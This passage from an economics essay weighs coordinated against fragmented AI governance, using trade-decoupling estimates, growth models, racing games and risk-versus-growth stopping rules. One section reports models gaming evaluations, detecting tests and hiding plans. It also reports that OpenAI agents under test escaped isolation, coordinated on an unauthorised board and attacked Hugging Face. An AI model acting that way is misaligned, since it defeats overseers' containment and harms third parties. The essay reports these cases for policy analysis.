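The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has studied split supply chains in some detail, though its main study predates the current AI boom. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) models trade barriers that rise until they eliminate nearly all high-tech trade between rival centres. It covers three possible splits: the United States against China, the rich countries of the OECD against China, and a three-way split among the United States, China and Germany. It models each split twice, once with other countries free to trade with every centre and once with each of them required to join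 the centre it already trades with most.

Cerdeiro and colleagues counted three kinds of loss. Countries export less, so their companies invest and hire less. Workers and capital move into industries where they produce less. Less knowledge also crosses borders, and research done abroad had been adding about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading economies. Together these losses could lower gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, by around 5% in many countries. That is about ten times the estimated cost of the tariffs that the United States and China had imposed on each other, according to The Star's *IMF’s Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP* (2021).

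Countries caught between the US and China have the most reason to worry about having to choose one. Counting only the effects of workers and capital moving between industries, Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated that a US-China split would raise South Korea's potential output by 0.1% if Korea could trade with both sides, but lower it by 2% if Korea had to pick one. Japan's would rise by 0.1% in the first case and fall by 1% in the second. Mexico would gain either way, because it depends heavily on the American market and would face less Chinese competition there.

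Later IMF estimates vary with the depth of the split. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) considers a scenario in which trade integration between China and the OECD returns to its 2000 level. World GDP would be 4.5% lower in the long run if countries brought production home, and up to 1.8% lower if they moved their purchases to friendly countries. Central Banking's *‘Geo-economic fragmentation’ could cut GDP by 12%, says IMF* reports a broader IMF range for losses from economic fragmentation, from 0.2% to 7% of world GDP, with losses of up to 12% in some countries.

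At most part of the 5% loss should be attributed to fragmented AI rules. The IMF economists studied trade barriers, and two countries with quite different AI laws can still trade chips freely. A coordinated regime might also keep the barriers, as Amodei's coalition would by denying advanced chips to China. Coordination would avoid the 5% loss only if governments that agree on AI limits also reopen high-tech trade.

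### Arbitrage and the case for common rules

Even if they trade freely, countries with different rules face regulatory arbitrage, in which businesses move, or supply services from abroad, to take advantage of weaker rules. If a government tolerates this, its citizens remain exposed to the harm its rules are meant to prevent, and companies that obey the law lose customers to companies that don't. If it enforces its rules against foreign suppliers, they may have to build a separate product for that country or leave. A government can therefore reduce arbitrage, but often only by fragmenting the world market further.

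Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate, then companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement. Companies can still withdraw after that. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe.

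Lancieri and colleagues saw four possible results at the world level. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may harmonise. One large market's rules may become the standard everywhere because companies prefer to make a single product, as Apple did when it adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Or countries may insist on full control whatever the consequences, and companies then build separate products for separate markets. Lancieri and colleagues expected governments to insist on their independence where it mattered most to them and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) similarly suggested that harmonisation might begin in clubs of countries with shared interests.

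Harmonisation is worthwhile when differing rules are expensive and countries want similar things. In merger control, for example, a single authority can block a large international merger, so governments had a strong reason to bring their reviews closer together. Separate rules work well enough when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from operating on a large scale.

A common rule can save a company money even if it is somewhat stricter than the national rules it replaces. Suppose complying with each country's AI rules costs a company $2 million a year, whatever its size. A company operating in ten countries would spend $20 million a year. If complying with the common rule cost $3 million, the company would save $17 million. That is 0.17% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 17% for one that sells $100 million.

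The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI regulation and the case for a federal moratorium* argues that the costs of complying with American states' AI rules are largely fixed and so weigh most on small companies. It is an advocacy paper, but the logic applies to countries too. A shared international rule would reduce these costs, but each country would have to live under a rule it would not have chosen. That drawback may be small for a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, since hardly any government wants models to do that. It would be much larger for a rule on political speech.

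Common rules seem more worthwhile for testing frontier models than for most everyday uses of AI. A company trains one expensive model and sells it in many countries, so repeating the same safety test in each adds cost and little information. Regulatory arbitrage is also more harmful here, since a country that bans a dangerous kind of training gains little if the company moves to a neighbouring country. Companies would benefit from common rules too, and a weak rule would save them the most money, which is partly why Lancieri and colleagues worry about harmonisation on the companies' terms.

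### What restricting AI could cost

The largest estimates concern limits on AI itself. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs, including research, and can make copies of themselves.

The difference comes mainly from research. In Tool World, the effective number of researchers is (1 + *t*)*H*, where *H* is the number of human researchers and *t* is the help each gets from AI, which Sytsma set between 0.1 and 0.9. Research can grow only about as fast as the human research workforce, however good the tools are. In Agent World, the effective number is *H* + *aN*, where *N* is the number of AI researchers and *a* is the output of each relative to a human researcher's. As computing gets cheaper, *N* can grow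 far beyond the number of people.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, and by 2045 Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average. Median growth was 2.0% in Tool World and 4.6% in Agent World, and at those rates Agent World's GDP would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years. The result depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma calls his values for that number highly speculative, and the largest is a thousand times the smallest.

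He also estimated the total loss from giving up agents until 2045 at 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 GDP, discounting future output by 8% a year. This is less than the 2045 gap might suggest, because most of the difference comes in the later years. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives more weight to the runs in which agents add little.

A delay costs less than a ban. In the median run, making agents able to copy themselves one year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP, at the same discount rate. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 20% and 380%. Sytsma calculated that each month was worth about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. If one of the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law delayed self-copying by the full length of the wait, it would cost 10% to 15% of a year's GDP on Sytsma's figures, and repeated waits could cost more.

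Sytsma's results are most useful as a rough ceiling on what a long and successful restriction might cost if the technology would otherwise have been safe. They are not estimates of the two regimes, because he modelled one economy with no rival states and assumed that the safety problems of autonomous AI had been solved. Tool World also differs from the restrictions under discussion, since it limits how independently AI may act, while the MIRI draft would limit how large a model people may train.

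### Limits on new models and limits on use

Most proposals for a coordinated regime would limit the training of new frontier models and leave existing ones in use. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that systems at least as powerful as today's would probably remain available under such an agreement. He also points out that developers could still make progress under a cap on training computation by improving their algorithms and data, unless the agreement also restricts that research, as the MIRI draft does.

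The use of existing AI models could still grow a lot. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, draws on US Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of firms were using AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. But a firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks. The paper estimates that by the middle of 2026 AI affected about 14% of work tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work.

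In their model, AI's effect on productivity depends on the product *m* × *d* × *g*, where *m* is the share of tasks that AI affects, *d* is the share of that work people do with AI, and *g* is the gain each time they do so, measured as a logarithm. In their middle scenario, *m* rises from 0.14 to 0.30 by 2030, *d* from 0.10 to 0.40, and *g* from 0.35 to 0.45. GDP is then 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 1.6% higher in their modest scenario and 32.4% higher in their extreme one.

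This formula lets us compare a freeze on use with a freeze on new models. A freeze on use holds *d* at its mid-2026 level. A freeze on new models certainly holds back *g*, but its effect on *m* is less clear, because people may find new tasks for old models. The table gives the share of AI's 2030 productivity effect that would remain, calculated from the paper's values with simple arithmetic.

| Scenario for 2030 | Use frozen | New models frozen, no new tasks | New models frozen, new tasks found for old ones |
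|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Substantial | 25% | 36% | 78% |
| Extreme | 17% | 16% | 56% |

In the middle scenario, freezing use loses three quarters of the effect. Freezing new models loses about a fifth if people keep finding tasks for the old ones, but nearly two thirds if they don't. The smaller loss seems closer to the truth. Korinek and colleagues based the 14% on the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude a good deal, so it is weak evidence of what existing models could do with more effort. They took their 2030 values from a range of tasks that researchers had rated as feasible for language models in 2024, well before the current models appeared.

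In the extreme scenario the advantage is less secure. Better models account for so much of the gain that freezing them could reduce growth as much as freezing use. A freeze on new models might also slow the spread of old ones if investors lost interest in building data centres, or speed it up by freeing chips that companies now use for training. Korinek and colleagues modelled neither effect. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that their scenarios also leave out political obstacles such as demands to pause AI.

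### How leading and lagging countries share the gains

For the *World Trade Report 2025*, WTO economists simulated AI's effect on trade under different assumptions about how far poorer economies catch up technologically. They extended their standard trade model to include AI services, lower trade costs and a shift of tasks from workers to AI, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. In the simulations, world trade in 2040 was 34% to 37% higher. TRT World's *AI could boost global trade by nearly 40 percent by 2040* (2025) puts the rise in world GDP at 12% to 13%. These world figures can hide large differences between countries.

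Those ranges are narrow, so the amount of catching up seems to make little difference to the world total, though it may matter a great deal to the countries doing it. A lagging state therefore can't count on the prospect of a large global gain to persuade the leaders to share AI. The simulations do not compare AI regimes, since none includes a cap on frontier models or a race between states.

Under a fragmented regime, the leaders keep most of the profits from their models. How much that matters depends on how AI affects the split of income between workers and owners. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, income from capital is 81% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while total income from labour is almost unchanged. They modelled a single economy, but if the same thing happened across borders, most of the gain would go to countries that own the chips, data centres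 and AI companies. Lagging states would still benefit from AI they could buy and research that others published. Some could use lighter rules to attract companies, or trade profitably with both blocs, at least until the blocs made them choose a side.

A common cap on new models would keep the leaders from pulling further ahead. In the short run, a lagging state would lose less productivity than the leaders if its people used AI less. Under the formula above, a country with a quarter of the leader's use loses a quarter as much productivity when better models are not released. But the cap would also make it harder for that state to build its own frontier industry. The state would then rely on other countries' models, so its gains from the agreement would depend largely on what the leaders had promised to share.

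### An invented example: 6% against 4%

Small differences in growth compound over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that income grows by 6% a year under the fragmented regime and by 4% under the coordinated one. After ten years, income is 1.06^10, or 1.79, times today's level under the fragmented regime and 1.04^10, or 1.48, times under the coordinated one. Income is then about 21% higher under the fragmented regime, and the coordinated regime takes almost five more years to reach the same level.

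The result changes if only part of this growth depends on frontier progress. Suppose 2 of the 6 percentage points would have happened without AI, and AI adds the other 4. The coordinated regime halves the speed of frontier progress. If everything AI adds depends on that progress, AI's contribution falls from 4 points to 2, which gives the 4% in the example. If only a fraction *f* of AI's contribution depends on it, growth under coordination is (6 − 2*f*)%.

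| Share of AI's contribution that depends on the frontier (invented) | Growth under coordination | Income after ten years, today = 1 | Lead of the fragmented world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 1.48 | 21% |
| Half | 5% | 1.63 | 10% |
| A quarter | 5.5% | 1.71 | 5% |

A 5% lead is about as large as the loss the IMF economists expected in many countries from technological decoupling. The 6% leaves out that loss. If the fragmented world also suffered it, the two worlds would end up about equal.

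The gap also depends on how long the limits last. If all the growth AI adds depends on the frontier, two years of limits leave the fragmented world about 4% richer than the coordinated one, or less if the postponed progress arrives quickly afterwards. Twenty years of limits leave it 46% richer.

The fraction *f* probably rises over time too. In the next few years, much of AI's contribution can come from wider use of existing models. Later, growth may depend far more on systems not yet built. In Sytsma's simulations, economies where AI agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than Tool World, while the largest gains came where agents did at least 90% of the research. A pause of one or two years, such as Amodei has in mind, could therefore cause a fairly small loss of growth, but waiting for decades, as MIRI is prepared to do, could cause a very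 large one if AI would otherwise have been safe.

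## Estimating catastrophic risk and weighing it against growth

Most of the growth estimates assumed that AI would be safe. If it may not be, the comparison also needs a hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that one has not happened yet. Nobody can measure that rate for advanced AI, so researchers have instead worked out what would raise or lower it and how high it could go before faster growth stopped being worth the risk.

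Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, as the Black Death did. They call it existential when humanity could never recover, for example because everyone is dead or a totalitarian regime has become impossible to remove. The economic models below concern existential catastrophes.

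### How a race can wear away safety

Safety testing takes time, so a developer who expects a rival to finish first has a reason to cut it short. Some of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made this point. One expected market pressure to push companies to release models even when the companies privately thought great harm was probable. Another changed their scores after reading other experts' comments and concluding that quite severe harms can be traced to corner-cutting and pressure to move faster. These opinions are anonymous, but a formal model supports the reasoning.

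*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

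Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this *s* is below 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with hostility and with the number of teams.

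Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Hostility | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
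|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners will be to its advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race.

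Both results have exceptions. When teams are less hostile to each other, it can be safer for everyone to know all teams' capabilities than for each team to know only its own, as the first and third rows of the table show. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and precautions barely slow them down, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

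The finding about knowledge sounds like an argument against inspections, but I would not give it much weight on that point.

Inspectors can confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit without publishing how close that rival is to the frontier. The teams in Armstrong's model also choose only once, so none can respond to what it learns. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed. They find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

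Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and reducing hostility between them through trust, shared technology and joint projects. A coordinated regime could do some of this, or set a minimum safety level *s* for everyone. A state in a fragmented regime can set a minimum for its own companies, but it may fall behind rivals that don't.

### The risks that coordination adds

A mistake in a common rule affects every country that adopts it. For instance, if member states cap the number of operations used in training, a dangerous system that needs fewer operations than the cap would be legal in all of them.

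Separate rules protect against some mistakes but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one set of rules has a 10% chance of overlooking a danger. If five states set their rules independently, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), but the chance that all of them do is only 0.001%. If one careless developer can cause a global catastrophe, a common set of rules is safer, because the chance of overlooking the danger is 10% rather than 41%. If one state with sound rules can protect the others, perhaps by developing a defence that mistaken common rules would have banned, separate rules are far safer. Governments copy one another, so in practice both figures for separate rules would be closer to 10%.

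Coordination could also concentrate power. A body able to find and shut down any large computing cluster would be useful to a future leader who wanted to stop all opposition. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, cites philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime keeps control through surveillance and indoctrination and has no outside enemy to bring it down. Merging rival teams makes the race in Armstrong's model safer, but it also leaves fewer independent groups able to resist.

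This danger is greatest under a strict global cap and much smaller under a scheme that only certifies national regulators. A race carries it too, since the winner might gain the same power without a treaty to restrain it. According to *AI acceleration*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner fears authoritarian control above all if China reaches superintelligence first.

### Reports, surveys and the Hugging Face attack

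The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, reviews the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes models' progress, in test settings, on abilities that could undermine human control. Some models can tell a test from real use, and some find ways to score well without doing the intended task and learn to hide their plans to do so. But the evidence was still not enough to determine reliably whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control. Experts' views on how likely that is vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

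Surveys give an idea of how widely estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. These estimates predate most of the capabilities that now worry people, and the respondents had no past cases to learn from.

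The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out.

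So containment can fail on a large scale at a leading company without the company noticing at first. But the attack alone isn't enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. That would also require knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble, and how often an escape of this kind would grow into something nobody could stop. It is also hard to say whether a different regime would have prevented the attack, since a company under no competitive pressure can still misconfigure a test.

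### How much risk growth is worth

Without a reliable hazard rate, one can still ask how high a rate would be acceptable. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered a society that can use an AI which speeds up growth but might kill everyone. If it uses the AI for *T* years, consumption per person rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. (Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not hostility.) The chance of surviving is *e*^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the annual hazard. To keep the model simple, Jones let all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which survivors consume *c* forever. Death counts as zero, so society should choose *T* to maximise

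*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming *c*. Population size and the weight given to the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of growth adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to a survivor's utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives the stopping rule

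*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones valued a year of life at about $250,000 and put annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should therefore use the AI until the ratio reaches *g*/*δ*.

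How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, utility is a constant plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When *γ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c* when *γ* = 1, and 7*c* − 1 when *γ* = 2.

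Jones assumed growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1%, so society stops when the ratio reaches 10. At *γ* = 1, log *c* has to rise to 4, which means people become about 55 times richer. At *γ* = 2, *c* only has to reach 11/7, or about 1.57.

| Curvature *γ* | Consumption when society stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
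| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones called both hazards "completely made up", and the one-percentage-point difference between them can change the answer from forty years of use to none.

In a second version, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

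| Curvature *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Supporters of fast development who expect AI to cure major diseases therefore have a stronger argument than those who promise only higher incomes. But Jones treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. He also left out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

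Under the stopping rule, poor countries should accept more risk than rich ones. At 10% growth and *γ* = 1, Americans, for whom a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, should refuse any hazard above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. In a country with a tenth of American consumption, a year of life is worth 6 + log 0.1, or about 3.7 years of consumption, so people should accept up to 2.7%. A poor lagging state could therefore agree with the United States about the danger and still want faster development.

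### Whether moving faster can be safer

In Jones's first model, a society that never uses the AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) questioned this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* by distinguishing two sources of danger. State risk comes every year from the technology a society already has, such as the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing something new. Their examples include work in a frontier virology lab and building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown.

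With state risk, moving faster can reduce the total danger. Suppose the world faces a catastrophic hazard of 1% a year until better technology makes it safe. If that takes ten years, the chance of surviving is *e*^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes five years and the chance rises to 95.1%. If progress stops before then, the hazard never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

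Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a second reason, based on wealth. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and giving up some consumption for safety hurts them less. The hazard may therefore rise while a society is still fairly poor and fall once it is rich, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution.

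The case for speed is weaker for transition risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the annual hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stage but multiplies the annual hazard by 2^*ζ*, so total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1). At *ζ* = 1, as in Jones's model, speed makes no difference. At *ζ* = 2, doubling the speed doubles total transition risk, as it might if developers had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. Stopping development altogether removes transition risk but leaves state risk in place. The December 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

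Much depends on whether safety keeps up with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and accelerating technology makes a catastrophe certain. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assumed that safety advances at a fixed rate and that the hazard depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of it. A dangerous model stays dangerous during a pause, but the pause gives safety time to catch up. AI may speed up some safety research, which favours moving faster. But building an inspectorate or training regulators probably takes years however good the AI is, which favours a slower pace.

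The wealth argument also depends on governments spending their wealth on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could stop them from doing so. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected similarly to an earlier version of the argument, saying that fear of conquest can drive states towards dangerous technology however rich they become. If so, one of the better arguments for fast growth is strongest when states coordinate.

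Trammell and Aschenbrenner did not oppose regulating risky technologies. Their argument is strongest against a broad, permanent slowdown and much weaker against a limit that targets dangerous models and lets the rest of the economy grow.

### Adding a hazard to the growth example

In the earlier example, income grew by 6% a year under the fragmented regime and 4% under the coordinated one. If we also assume an illustrative annual risk of catastrophe of 1% under fragmentation and 0.2% under coordination, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, under fragmentation and 0.998^10, or 98.0%, under coordination.

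| After ten years (invented numbers) | Fragmented | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| Income if people survive, today = 1 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| Expected income | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Utility if people survive (6 + log income) | 6.58 | 6.39 |
| Expected utility | 5.95 | 6.27 |

Fragmentation gives higher expected income but lower expected utility than coordination. In expected income, extinction counts only as lost money, which enough extra growth can make up. Under the utility function, which is Jones's with *γ* = 1, being alive at today's income is worth 6, and the extra income under fragmentation adds only 0.19. Fragmentation therefore raises a survivor's utility by 3% but lowers the chance of surviving by nearly 8%.

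To find the break-even hazard, keep coordination at 0.2% and let *h* be the annual hazard under fragmentation. The two regimes are equally good when

(1 − *h*)^10 × 6.58 = 6.27,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.49%. Below that, fragmentation is better. Judged by expected income alone, the break-even hazard would be about 2.1%. With *γ* = 2, it would be 0.38%.

The answer also depends on how much coordination slows growth. If a quarter of AI's contribution to growth depended on frontier progress, coordination would lower growth only to 5.5%, and the break-even hazard would fall to 0.27%. Coordination would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the hazard by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

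The hazard estimate for a coordinated regime should also include the dangers the regime itself creates. Suppose a permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and fragmentation still has a hazard of 1%. Coordination remains better until its total hazard reaches 0.71% a year. That leaves room for its mistakes and abuses of power to add about half a percentage point to the original 0.2%.

The survey figures are close enough to these thresholds that people could disagree about which regime is better. If growth under coordination is 4%, coordination is better only when fragmentation adds more than about 0.29 percentage points a year to the hazard, or roughly 3% over the decade. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. At that figure, the two regimes would be about equal only if all the danger fell within the decade and coordination removed all of it. At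 the superforecasters' 0.38%, fragmentation would be clearly better, but a researcher who gives 10% or more could reasonably prefer coordination even if it removed only a third of the danger.

Ten years of experience might not be enough to tell the two hazards apart, since people would probably survive under either. Coordination's 0.2% hazard also applies only while the agreement lasts. If the agreement collapsed after five years, and growth and the hazard both rose to their levels under fragmentation, expected utility would be 6.11, and coordination would lose about half its advantage.

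## Testing whether restraint or racing would last

The comparison also depends on how long each regime would last. The single-move games described earlier are only a rough guide to that, because real developers can change speed at any time and respond to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze what happens when developers can adjust in this way.

### Two developers and a moving safety line

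Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once it passes that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with safety.

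A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without danger, and their future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) times the current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β* but face a constant hazard *λ*, so the multiple is 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*). When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same.

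Firms that pace together give up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of profit growth, so they prefer joint pacing to joint racing only if the effective hazard is higher than that. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. It will slow down against a rival that always races only if the effective hazard exceeds this higher amount.

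| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. Both firms would be about 16% better off pacing, yet racing is also an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead over a rival that races throughout. Slowing down until the rival catches up would earn the leader 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing at once, so it races. This is again a stag hunt, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

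The agreement in the middle region needs no outside enforcement. Both firms can pace on the understanding that any breach starts a permanent race, and the threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium. In another version, a leader on the safety line gives up its lead by pacing while its rival races to catch up, and then both pace. If safety is too far behind the frontier, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

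The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are profit-maximising firms. They suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If profits grew at the rates in the earlier invented example, 6% a year under racing and 4% under pacing, the lower cutoff would be a hazard of 2% a year. With the utility function used in that example, society preferred coordination if it removed at least about 0.3 percentage points of annual hazard. At hazards between those two figures, people would be better off with restraint, but firms left to themselves would race.

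A government that cares whether its citizens survive should be willing to pace at a lower hazard than a firm would. But governments also fear domination, which the model represents as a larger *β*. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.8 and *α* stays at 2, the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.1 while the upper one stays at 1.0. Rivals who fear each other more would gain more from pacing together, but they could also end up racing over a wider range of hazards.

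Faster safety progress helps sustain pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a hazard of 0.6, where either outcome was possible before, only pacing would remain possible. This gives rivals a reason to fund safety research even if they can agree on nothing else. But faster progress may not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

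### How quickly a breach must come to light

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately, but in another version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, until the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race for *L* units of time while its rival still paces, and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival starts racing when it finds out, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the firm that broke the agreement keeps its lead until disaster strikes.

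With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *E*)/(*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*) + *E*/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*),

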